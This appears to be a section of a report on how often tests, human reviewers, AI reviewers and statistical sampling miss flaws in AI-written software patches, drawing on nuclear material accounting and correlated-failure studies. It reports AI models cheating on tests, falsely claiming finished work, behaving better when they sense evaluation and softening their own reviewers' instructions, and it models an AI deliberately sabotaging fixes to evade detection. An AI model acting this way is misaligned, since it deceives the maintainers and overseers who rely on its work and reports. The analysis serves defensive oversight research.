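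Tests also miss mistakes in fixes for ordinary bugs. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes PatchDiff, an audit of 877 AI-written patches that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real programming tasks. Running every test the developers had written exposed 68 wrong patches. PatchDiff then generated new inputs and compared each patched program with the developers' own fix. It flagged 260 patches for behaving differently, and the developers' tests had caught only 45 of those. Different behaviour isn't always wrong. People examined 77 of the flagged patches and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, but couldn't decide about the other 51.

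If those 77 are typical, between 61 and 204 of the 215 newly flagged patches were wrong, depending on how many of the undecided cases were wrong. The developers' full set of tests would then have missed between 47% and 75% of the wrong patches that either method could find, and any wrong patches that neither method found would raise that rate. Software can also misread the test logs. UTBoost, another audit in the same source, repaired the software that reads them, and this alone changed the verdict on 79 patches.

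### Models that aim at the test

Tests lose much of their value when the AI doing the work aims to pass them rather than solve the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking. Training on test results can encourage it, even in an AI that has no plan to harm anyone.

In the spring of 2026, AI models had high rates of cheating and false claims of success. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished the task in 29% of samples. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model), Claude Mythos Preview's cheating rate on impossible coding problems was 37.5%, and fell to 20% when the prompt discouraged cheating.

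Newer models do better on most measures. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) cites Anthropic's June card, in which Claude Fable 5 summarised its coding work dishonestly 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports a recent test of 25 scenarios by Gray Swan, an AI security startup. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated 4.1%, while models from several other companies exceeded 10%. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. There is at least one exception. In OpenAI's November card, as thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing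 their work.

The rate depends heavily on the test. On a different benchmark, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found cheating rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5. In one environment that offered an obvious shortcut, Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results very tentative. Some of the cheating was also hard to spot. At first the grader seemed to be marking honest runs as cheating, because Fable's descriptions of its solutions were convincing, but the numbers in the descriptions didn't match the ones in the code.

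If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, low rates of misbehaviour in tests may understate how often it misbehaves in ordinary work. Anthropic found in its audits that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company gives almost no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

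In a patching programme, the gaming rates on impossible tasks apply only to jobs that nobody could do as asked. If 3% of jobs are like that and the system games a third of them, 1% of its outputs will pass their tests without solving the problem. Maintainers can catch some of these by running tests that the system never sees and by comparing the code with the system's description of it.

### Review by a person

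A human reviewer can notice problems that no test covers, such as a patch that fixes a symptom but not its cause, or one that quietly breaks another feature. But reviewers may miss problems they don't think to look for, and an approval doesn't show how carefully they read. Another reviewer, a user or an attacker usually finds the missed problem later.

METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three well-known software projects to review 296 patches written by models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Nearly all of these patches had passed automated tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and they didn't know whether a person or an AI system had written each patch. They approved only 68% of the human patches. After adjusting for this, METR found that maintainers would reject roughly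 half of the AI patches that had passed the tests.

The maintainers rejected some patches for poor style, and others because they failed to fix the problem or broke other code, so the result doesn't mean that half of the patches were dangerous. Unlike human contributors, the AI agents also had no chance to respond to comments. The 68% is perhaps more useful to a planner. Reviewers rejected almost a third of patches that real projects had accepted, though they worked without their usual automatic tools. If competent people disagree that often about the same patch, a single approval is fairly weak evidence.

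METR didn't plant any flaws, so its study can't show how many bad patches a maintainer would accept, and any miss rate for human review is an assumption. Bowkis and colleagues give two reasons to expect a higher miss rate for AI work than for human work. Training rewards output that human judges approve of, so the mistakes that remain are mostly ones that judges overlook. AI systems also make mistakes that people wouldn't make, and reviewers have had little practice spotting them. Their argument is about AI alignment research, where correct answers are harder to recognize than in software, so the effect is probably weaker for patches.

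Review also takes time. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) cites 16 minutes for a person to judge whether one patch fixes the root cause. It treats this as too long to spend on every patch, so its method uses automatic checks to remove failed patches before anyone reads them. At 16 minutes each, 10,000 patches would take about 2,700 hours, or just over seven hours a day for a year, including weekends. A large company could easily pay for this, but many of the patches would go to small projects that depend on volunteers.

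*AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) notes that those volunteers already receive very many vulnerability reports, some of them plausible but sent without showing that the flaw is real. If the number of patches doubles and the reviewing hours stay the same, each patch gets eight minutes. Accuracy presumably drops, though by how much is another assumption, because reviewers have less time and because someone who has approved forty good patches in a row may stop expecting a bad one.

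A planner could measure how often reviewers miss faults by putting some patches with known faults into the review queue, counting how many the reviewers catch, and removing any they miss before release. If reviewers catch 60 out of 100, the true miss rate is probably between 30% and 50%. Even if they catch all 100, it could be as high as 3%. Repeating the exercise with a longer queue would show how volume affects attention. The more closely the planted faults resemble real ones, the more reliable the results, though reviewers who know about the exercise may read more carefully than usual.

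### Review by another model

An AI reviewer could read all 10,000 patches in full, but its approval means only that it reported no flaws. As with human review, a miss usually becomes known only when someone else finds the flaw.

The best current models find most known flaws. On an Anthropic benchmark of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Claude Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and Opus 5.5 found 81.3%, so they missed about 10% and 19%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Flaws in new patches may be harder to find, because the models might have read about the published vulnerabilities during training. A security firm also told Anthropic that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found had been missed by every other frontier model the firm had tried. Using several models as reviewers will therefore still miss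 some flaws, and a close copy of the model that wrote a patch may overlook the same flaws the original did.

The wider evidence on AI reviewers is less encouraging. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* draws on experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, mostly on large, difficult tasks. When the working AI launched its own reviewer, the instructions it gave sometimes made the review much less critical. Misleading accounts of the work could persuade reviewers that a task was complete. Reviewers' scores could be a poor guide to progress, since runs that cheated accomplished less but looked better. Reviewers were also much more likely to miss cheating when not told what kind to look for.

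The author gave about a 70% chance that such behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year, so current models may be better. Defenders can still take some easy precautions. People can write the reviewer's instructions themselves, name the faults that matter, and show the reviewer the code without its author's explanation.

### Plausible miss rates

The rates below are for honest mistakes in patches that reach each check. Multiplying the rates of successive checks makes sense only if the checks tend to miss different flaws.

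| Check | Plausible miss rate | Measured or assumed | Grounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proof, with a specification that people wrote and tested | 1–5% | Assumed | Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the proved protocols, but 16 around them |
| Proof, with an AI-written specification that nobody reviewed | 25–50% | Assumed | In *Spec-Harness*, about a quarter of accepted specifications were useless, and many others were too weak |
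| Tests, when the author can keep trying until a patch passes | 65–80% | Measured, indirectly | Laboratory results from Zhang and colleagues |
| All of a project's own tests, on patches that have passed a smaller set | 45–75% | Measured, indirectly | The PatchDiff audit, if its sample is typical |
| Careful review by a person, about 16 minutes per patch | 30–60% | Assumed | Maintainers often disagree, but nobody in METR's study planted flaws |
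| Hurried review by a person | 60–90% | Assumed | Less time and less attention for each patch |
| Review by a leading model, for published flaws | 10–19% | Measured | Anthropic's benchmark of 1,829 vulnerabilities |
| Review by a leading model, for new patches | 20–50% | Assumed | Unfamiliar flaws, and the weaknesses that Redwood Research describes |

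## Counting flaws over the whole programme

A miss rate describes a check on one job. To see what it implies for a programme, suppose the system deliberately leaves a flaw in 10 of the 10,000 fixes. If the check catches 90% of sabotaged fixes, an average of one will get through, and there is a 65% chance that at least one will.

Let s be the number of sabotaged fixes and m the miss rate. The check catches any one of them with probability 1 − m. If its misses are independent of each other, which flaws with a shared cause might not be, it catches all of them with probability (1 − m)ˢ. So

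expected number that get through = sm

chance that at least one gets through = 1 − (1 − m)ˢ.

| Sabotaged fixes | Share the check catches | Expected number that get through | Chance that at least one gets through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 90% | 1 | 65% |
| 10 | 99% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 100 | 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 10 | 30% | 7 | Over 99.99% |

The last row is roughly what to expect from automatic tests alone, given the miss rates in the AI Cyber Challenge study. The first and third rows are nearly the same because cutting a check's miss rate to a tenth gains the defender almost nothing if the system sabotages ten times as many fixes. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, warns more generally that even a very small failure rate can produce many failures when people use an AI system millions of times.

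Neither formula includes the total of 10,000 jobs, so ten sabotaged fixes would be just as likely to get through in a programme of 100 jobs if the check were equally good. But they would then make up a tenth of the system's work, and someone would probably notice that so much of it was bad. In a programme of 10,000 they make up only one job in a thousand, which is easier to miss.

### More attempts, more chances of a catch

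The same arithmetic helps the defender. The chance that the check catches at least one sabotaged fix is 1 − mˢ. If the check catches 90% of sabotaged fixes and there are 10 of them, all ten would get through only once in ten billion programmes. Even tests that miss 70% of bad patches would catch at least one of the ten 97% of the time. Sabotaging many fixes is therefore a large risk for a system that aims to stay in use, which is a serious argument against expecting diffuse sabotage at all.

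The argument is stronger still if people stop the programme at the first catch. The chance that any sabotaged fix gets through is then m, because later ones can get through only if the first one does. The average number that get through before the first catch is m + m² + m³ and so on, or m ÷ (1 − m). With a check that catches 90% of sabotaged fixes, the chance is 10% and the average is 0.11, whether the system plans to sabotage 10 fixes or 1,000. Stopping at the first catch would cut the 65% in the original example to 10%.

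This requires the result of each check to arrive before the next job goes out, which rules out any flaw that surfaces years later. It also requires people to recognize the flaw they caught as deliberate, because otherwise they have no reason to stop.

### Telling sabotage from honest mistakes

If the baseline fault rate is 2%, the 10,000 fixes contain about 200 accidental flaws as well as the 10 deliberate ones. A check that catches 90% of flaws would find about 180 of the accidental ones and 9 of the deliberate ones. The chance that a flaw picked at random from these 189 is deliberate is 9 in 189, or just under 5%.

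Even that figure applies only if the system is a saboteur. If the defender initially put the chance of that at 10%, the probability that a single caught flaw was deliberate is about 0.5%. The assumed 2% suits easy fixes. Honest mistakes are more common on harder work, so each flaw caught there is even weaker evidence of sabotage.

So a maintainer who catches a sabotaged fix will most likely send it back for correction and carry on. Let r be the chance that people recognize a caught sabotaged fix for what it is. Each sabotaged fix then ends the programme with probability r(1 − m), and if the system continues for long enough, the average number that get through before the end is

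m ÷ (r(1 − m)).

With m = 10% and r = 2%, this is about 5.6, fifty times the 0.11 the defender could expect if every catch were recognizable. Being almost certain of a catch therefore helps the defender much less than it first appears to. How much less depends on r, which nobody has measured.

Defenders can raise r by looking at the caught flaws together. Nine extra flaws would not stand out in a total of 189, because the number of honest flaws caught would vary by about 13 either way from one programme to the next, but they might be obvious in a smaller group. Suppose half of the jobs are so easy that the system normally fails only one in a thousand. The check should then catch four or five flaws among those 5,000 jobs. If it catches 13, which would happen by chance less than one time in a thousand, the defender has good reason to investigate. This works only if the extra flaws are in the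 easy jobs and the defender has a reliable figure for how often the system should fail there.

### What a sample can establish

A defender could examine a random sample of finished jobs much more thoroughly than the routine check does. Suppose people examine 300 of the 10,000 fixes and find nothing wrong. If the true fault rate were p, the chance of a clean sample would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. At p = 1% this is 4.9%, so the defender can say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is no higher than about 1%.

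For a sample of any size n, the limit comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms, and using the fact that the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, gives

p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. A fault rate below 1% may be enough for ordinary quality control, but 1% of 10,000 fixes is 100 flaws. If the programme contained 10 sabotaged fixes, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them only 26% of the time.

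Enlarging the sample improves the chance of catching a bad job only slowly. To have a 95% chance of including at least one bad job from a total of 10,000, the defender must examine about 300 jobs if 100 are bad, about 2,600 if 10 are bad, and 9,500 if only one is. Sampling therefore can't offer much assurance against a single disastrous flaw unless the defender inspects nearly every job.

These figures also assume that a thorough examination never misses a flaw. If it misses half of them, a clean sample of 300 shows only that the fault rate is below about 2%, so there could still be up to about 200 flaws.

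Nuclear inspectors face a related choice between checking more items and examining each one more closely. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) explains how the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) usually measures its effectiveness. The agency assumes that someone has taken a set amount of nuclear material and calculates the chance of finding at least one defective item. It repeats this for a range of scenarios, from a few items with gross defects to many with smaller ones.

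For example, suppose 8 kg of plutonium is missing from a store of 1,000 containers. If it all came from two containers, a crude scale would detect the loss in either one, but a random sample of 50 would include at least one of them only about 10% of the time. If 8 g came from every container, every sample would include an affected container, but only a very precise scale would detect the loss. An inspector with a fixed budget has to split it between crude measurements of many containers and precise measurements of a few. A defender has to make a similar split between quick checks on many patches and slow examination of a few.

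In practice, samples from a large programme won't be clean, because honest mistakes will turn up in them. The defender then wants to know whether the fault rate is higher than it should be. Let p₀ be the baseline fault rate and p₁ the higher rate that the defender hopes to detect. The number of jobs to inspect is about

n = [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)]².

The 1.645 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real rise (its power). For a rise from 2% to 2.2%, the top of the fraction is about 0.354 and the bottom is 0.002, so n is about 31,000, three times the number of jobs in the programme.

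| Extra flaws in 10,000 jobs | Rise in the fault rate | Jobs to inspect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 2% to 3% | About 1,400 |
| 20 | 2% to 2.2% | About 31,000 |
| 10 | 2% to 2.1% | About 123,000 |

Because the gap between the two rates is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the inspection work. A determined inspector could reliably detect the rise in the fault rate from about 100 sabotaged fixes, but not from 10 or 20. Even if people inspected all 10,000 jobs perfectly and repaired every flaw, including the 20 extra ones, they would have only about a 42% chance of concluding that the fault rate had risen, so they would probably give the same system more work.

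The calculation also assumes that the defender knows the 2% baseline, which is optimistic. A baseline taken from the system's own earlier work may already include sabotage. One taken from human engineers or a different model may be off because they make innocent mistakes at a different rate. Even with a perfectly comparable group of honest workers, the defender would have to inspect about 64,000 jobs from each group to detect the rise to 2.2%, because they would have to estimate both rates.

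### Material unaccounted for

People who guard plutonium have worked on this problem for decades. A reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, handles it in bulk and can't simply count it. At each stocktaking, accountants measure what is there and calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

If nothing has gone missing and every measurement is perfect, the answer is zero. Real measurements have errors, so the inspector must decide whether a positive figure is too large to be an accident. *Analysis of Decision Procedures for a Sequence of Inventory Periods* (Avenhaus, 1982) distinguishes *abrupt diversion*, taking a large amount in one accounting period, from *protracted diversion*, taking the same amount a little at a time. These correspond closely to concentrated and diffuse sabotage.

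In a large nuclear plant, measurement error can hide a large loss of plutonium. *Hybrid Statistical Testing for Nuclear Material Accounting Data and/or Process Monitoring Data* (Burr, Hamada and colleagues, 2015) considers a plant that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. The measurement error has a standard deviation, or typical size, of 0.3%, which is 24 kg. To keep false alarms to 5%, the inspector raises an alarm only when the measured loss exceeds 1.65 standard deviations. For a real loss to trigger the alarm 95% of the time, it must be another 1.65 standard deviations above that threshold, or 3.3 in all. That is about 79 kg (the paper prints 92 kg, apparently by mistake), roughly ten times the 8 kg loss the IAEA aims to detect.

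Taking stock more often can make a steady loss harder to detect. If someone takes 3.3 times the standard deviation of the yearly balance in equal monthly amounts, a single test on the whole year's balance detects the loss 95% of the time, while 12 monthly tests detect it only about 44% of the time. This assumes that the monthly errors are independent and have equal standard deviations, and that both methods have a 5% chance of a false alarm over the year.

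The monthly tests do worse for two reasons. Any of the 12 tests can give a false alarm, so each needs a stricter threshold. Also, over 12 months the loss grows twelvefold, while the random errors partly cancel and grow only about three and a half times, so the loss is easier to see in the total.

By contrast, the monthly tests are better than the yearly test at detecting a sudden loss. If someone takes half as much but all in one month, the monthly tests detect it about 99.9% of the time and the yearly test only 50%.

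### The result of Avenhaus and Jaech

An inspector doesn't know which pattern to expect. In *On Subdividing Material Balances in Time and/or Space* (1981), Avenhaus and Jaech asked whether dividing the accounts into smaller pieces helps. They found that when the diverter chooses the pattern that is hardest to detect, the best test adds up the balances for the whole span and ignores the intermediate stocktakings.

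Avenhaus sets out the proof. Let M be the total amount taken, σ the standard deviation of the error in the summed balance, and z the alarm threshold in standard deviations (1.645 for a 5% false alarm rate). The chance of detection is

Φ(M/σ − z),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed error is less than x standard deviations above its average. With M/σ = 3.3, this gives the 95% in the example.

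The proof first assumes that the inspector knows the diverter's pattern. The Neyman–Pearson lemma then gives the best test, a weighted sum of the period balances. Next, the diverter chooses the pattern that makes this test weakest. For independent and equal errors, that means taking the same amount in every period. The ideal weights against that pattern are equal, so the best test is the plain total of the balances.

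The plain total's chance of detecting a loss depends only on how much is missing, not on when it was taken. The 95% is therefore guaranteed however the diverter spreads the loss, and switching to another pattern would not help the diverter. The inspector has no reason to switch tests either, since the plain total is already the best test against the pattern the diverter has chosen.

The result depends on several assumptions. The measurement errors follow a normal distribution, and the inspector knows their sizes and how they are related. The number of periods, the total amount taken and the false alarm rate for the whole span are fixed. The diverter plans everything at the start, and the inspector makes one decision at the end. Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg (1985) add in *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material in a Sequence of Balance Periods* that the plant operator must not have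 falsified the data, which they call a very important point.

Assuming a single decision at the end causes the most trouble in practice. An inspector who waits a year has the best chance of detecting a gradual loss, but by then the material may be in a weapon. Avenhaus and colleagues describe this as a conflict between detecting a loss reliably and detecting it early, and they found no procedure that was best in all circumstances. An inspector also can't run every available test, because that would produce too many false alarms. In *Game-Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, Zamir (1993) also finds that the cumulative test is the right one when the time of detection doesn't matter, then considers a game in which early detection matters and the diverter can back out partway.

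Testing over a fixed span also allows a loss to be split between two tests. Burr and colleagues imagine a diverter who takes the 3.3 standard deviations from July of one year to June of the next. Each yearly test then covers only half of the loss and misses it half the time, so the overall chance of detection drops from 95% to 75%.

They recommend a running total known as Page's test. After each period, the inspector adds the latest discrepancy to the score, subtracts a small allowance, and resets the score to zero if it is negative. Honest errors rarely push the score up for long, but a persistent loss does. In their calculations, the test detected the loss spread across two years about 79% of the time and a loss of the same size within one period about 99% of the time, with one false alarm in roughly 20 years. An earlier talk, *Development of Pattern Recognition Options for Combining Safeguards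 Subsystems* (Burr, Hamada and Skurikhin, 2012), describes a 1980s reply to Avenhaus and Jaech that used two such tests at once, one tuned to abrupt losses and the other to protracted ones.

The talk also shows that a loss is much harder to detect when it is spread across many places. In one set of simulations, the method detected a large loss 85% of the time when it came from a single tank, but only 7% of the time when it came from all the tanks, barely above the 5% false alarm rate.

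A discrepancy is useful only if someone acts on it. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, describes accounting discrepancies that stayed unresolved for years without anyone treating them as violations. When measurement error is always a possible explanation, it is easy to keep accepting it, and maintainers could come to accept honest error as the explanation for flaws in the same way.

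### Where the comparison fails

Plutonium that enters a plant must either leave it or still be there, so the material balance should be zero whoever runs the plant. No similar law fixes how many flaws 10,000 patches should contain. The closest substitute is the baseline fault rate, an estimate that varies with the difficulty of the work and the skill of the system.

Any gram of plutonium is as good as another, and a weapon needs several kilograms, so a diverter has to take a substantial total. The theorem can therefore fix M. Flaws, however, are not interchangeable, and a saboteur might need hundreds of them or only one. If one is enough, there is no slow accumulation for a cumulative test to detect.

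The theorem also assumes that measurement errors don't depend on the diverter's choices, whereas the miss rate of a software check may well depend on which flaws a saboteur leaves. But the defender of software is better off in one respect, because a latent flaw stays in the code, where someone can still find and repair it, while stolen plutonium is gone.

The advice to add up before judging does apply here. Imagine that the 10,000 fixes go to 100 projects, with one sabotaged fix in each, and that inspectors eventually find every flaw. At a baseline flaw rate of 2%, they would expect two flaws in each project and find three. No maintainer would find this suspicious, since about a third of projects without sabotage would have three or more. Across the whole programme, inspectors would expect 200 flaws, give or take about 14, and would find 300. That is far too many to be chance, but only someone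 who collects the counts from all 100 projects can see it. The counts have to come from people or tools independent of the system, just as nuclear inspectors need data the operator hasn't falsified.

Pooling the counts limits how much sabotage can pass as honest error but doesn't eliminate it. With a known baseline flaw rate of 2% and perfect inspection of every job, the defender has an 80% chance of noticing about 36 extra flaws in 10,000 jobs. In a million jobs, the number is about 350, which is roughly a tenth of the earlier share of the work but ten times as many flaws.

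If the baseline is uncertain, the limit is much looser. A defender who can't rule out an honest flaw rate of 3% has no grounds for suspicion when 300 flaws turn up in 10,000 jobs, or when 30,000 turn up in a million. Inspecting more of the same system's work won't establish the honest rate, because it counts honest and deliberate flaws together.

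## Estimating how far flaws are shared

A defender whose check misses some flaws can add a second check. If two reviewers each miss 1% of flaws, we can multiply 1% by 1% to find that one flaw in 10,000 gets past both, but only if their misses are independent. Misses are independent when one reviewer missing a flaw doesn't change the probability that the other misses it too.

When an estimate multiplies the failure rates of several safety layers, the assumption that most changes the result is how far the layers share flaws. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety measures that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the measures always fail in the same conditions, all ten fail together 10% of the time, so nine of them add no protection.

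The hope that redundancy will make software more reliable comes from its success in hardware. As *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* explains, hardware parts wear out separately, so a spare usually still works when the original fails. Software fails because of design mistakes rather than wear, and two people can make the same mistake.

### The beta factor

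Reliability engineers use the *beta-factor model* for cases between fully independent and identical failures. It assumes that a share β (beta) of each component's failures has a common cause that makes every component fail at once, and that the other failures are independent. If each of n reviewers misses a share m of flaws, the share that all of them miss is about

βm + ((1 − β)m)ⁿ.

For two reviewers with m = 1% and β = 0.1, the first term is 0.1% and the second is 0.008%. The total is about 0.11%, eleven times the 0.01% expected if all misses were independent, even though only a tenth of each reviewer's misses are shared.

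| Share of misses with a common cause (β) | Two reviewers who each miss 1% | Two reviewers who each miss 20% | Five reviewers who each miss 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.01% | 4% | 0.03% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 5.2% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 11% | 10% |
| 1 | 1% | 20% | 20% |

The term βm doesn't contain n, so adding reviewers can't reduce it. If reviewers each miss 20% of flaws and β is 0.1, even a hundred reviewers would all miss the same 2%. β also matters more when the reviewers are good. Raising it from 0 to 0.1 multiplies the joint miss rate by eleven for the pair who each miss 1%, but only by 1.3 for the pair who each miss 20%.

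A defender can estimate β by planting flaws and counting how many both reviewers miss. This is practical for weak reviewers. When each misses 20% of 500 planted flaws, the defender should expect about 20 joint misses if the misses are independent and about 55 if β is 0.5. Estimating β is much harder for strong reviewers. By the rule of three, showing that the joint miss rate is below 0.01% would take 30,000 planted flaws with no joint misses. Anyone who quotes a rate that low probably got it by multiplying the reviewers' individual miss rates, which assumes independence.

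### Programs written separately

The best-known test of independence involved programmers rather than reviewers. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. John Knight and Nancy Leveson doubted that the versions would fail independently, so for *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), they had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked from one specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before all 27 ran on the same million.

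Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the others passed more than 99% of the tests. But several programs failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some tests eight programs failed.

Critics blamed casual programming for the shared failures. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) answered that a NASA-led group had since reached the same conclusion with 20 programs, developed by a method close to the critics' own. The paper's figures also show that diversity still helped. On average, a single version failed on about 700 tests in a million, and a majority vote of three versions failed on about 40, a 94% reduction. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed on only about 1.5. In the beta-factor model, these figures imply a β of roughly 5 or 6%.

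Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests. In the million tests that followed, 27 of the 48 never failed, but two or more programs failed together on 429 tests. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number would have been 115.

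Many of the agents made the same geometry mistake. The specification requires a check of whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake appeared in programs written in different languages and by different companies' agents.

Majority voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131, and Ron and colleagues conclude that N-version programming with AI agents is useful. These averages overstate the benefit of voting, because one program failed 10,469 tests, more than half of all recorded failures. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173.

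Voting almost eliminated mistakes that only one program made but did little about the mistake that many programs made, so most of the remaining failures were shared. The published counts fit a simple model in which 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 tests. A randomly chosen trio contains at least two of those 18 programs 31% of the time, and 31% of 419 is about 131, the average that Ron and colleagues report. The implied β is about a third, or about three quarters without the worst program. Since one geometrical error accounts for so much of the sharing, the comparison with the students' 5 or 6% is weak evidence that AI systems share more mistakes than people do.

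### Why separate work fails together

The students worked separately, so their failures must have coincided for some other reason. Eckhardt and Lee had offered an explanation in 1985, which is that some inputs are hard for everyone. Let θ (theta) be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on a particular input. Two versions written separately then both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaging over all inputs gives

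chance that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

If two versions failed independently, the probability that both fail would equal the first term alone. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It is positive unless every input is equally hard, and when it is positive, the two versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

The same reasoning applies to reviewers. Suppose 2% of flaws are subtle, and each of two reviewers misses half of the subtle ones and none of the others. Each reviewer then misses 1% of all flaws, so if their misses were independent, both would miss 0.01%. But even if the reviewers have nothing in common except the work, both miss a quarter of the subtle flaws, which is 0.5% of all flaws, or fifty times the independent figure.

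Ron and colleagues note that programmers with similar training or reference books tend to misread an ambiguous specification in the same way. But Knight and Leveson found that many coincident failures came from faults that were in unrelated parts of the programs and happened to affect the same inputs. A defender who compares two flawed patches line by line may therefore not see that they will fail together. Testing may not reveal this either. In a study of eight programs, extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind correlated failures, perhaps because people who write tests overlook the same cases as people who write programs.

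A later extension by Littlewood and Miller is more encouraging. If the two versions come from different methods, the variance in the formula becomes a covariance, which is negative when the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other. Two such checks can then fail together less often than independence predicts. For example, a proof-checker is as reliable on a long argument as on a short one but can't detect that the specification omits something important, while a person might notice the omission but lose concentration on page 40.

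A recent model of AI errors has a similar structure. In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026), each model's tendency to err on a question is

Z = √ρ U + √(1 − ρ) ξ,

where U is a random factor that all the models share, ξ (xi) is the model's own random factor, and ρ (rho) sets how much the shared factor matters. The model makes a mistake when Z crosses a threshold. With ρ = 0.5, two reviewers who each miss 1% of flaws would both miss about 0.13%, much the same as with a β of 0.12.

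### How often language models make the same mistakes

Language models learn from much of the same text, so there is reason to expect their mistakes to overlap. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% by chance. Across 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with 13%.

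Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they had different makers and designs. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models, using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected by chance between accurate models. If the trend continues, better models will have a lower miss rate m but a higher β. Halving m while doubling β would not change βm, the part that extra reviewers can't remove.

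Newer studies also find a lot of overlap. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three leading companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. Among human forecasters, the usual figure is between 0.1 and 0.3. A standard formula converts such a correlation, r, into the number of independent opinions that N opinions are worth:

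effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)r).

Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.59 between small models estimating quantities, which makes 30 answers worth 1.65 independent ones. Adding more models can't raise the effective number above 1 ÷ r, where r is the correlation, or about 1.7 in this case. *Hidden Clones* (2026) found that 17 models from eight families were worth between 2.5 and 3.6 independent voters when answering questions about images.

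These numbers matter most when the models vote or average their answers. They matter less in review, where one reviewer who reports a flaw may be enough. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how large the difference can be. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

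It may be hard to tell which model is right about a legal question, but a software reviewer can often demonstrate a flaw by making the program fail. A panel of AI reviewers could therefore do much better on software than the voting results suggest. There would still be flaws that every reviewer misses. All 15 models were wrong on 1.6% of the legal questions, which is about a sixth of the questions the best model got wrong. If the models' errors were independent, all 15 would fail on only about one question in 70 million, even if each model were wrong 30% of the time.

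The evidence closest to patching comes from *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems in five languages. A majority vote of five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all five programs, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Changing the instructions, for example by asking for an unconventional solution, made almost no difference.

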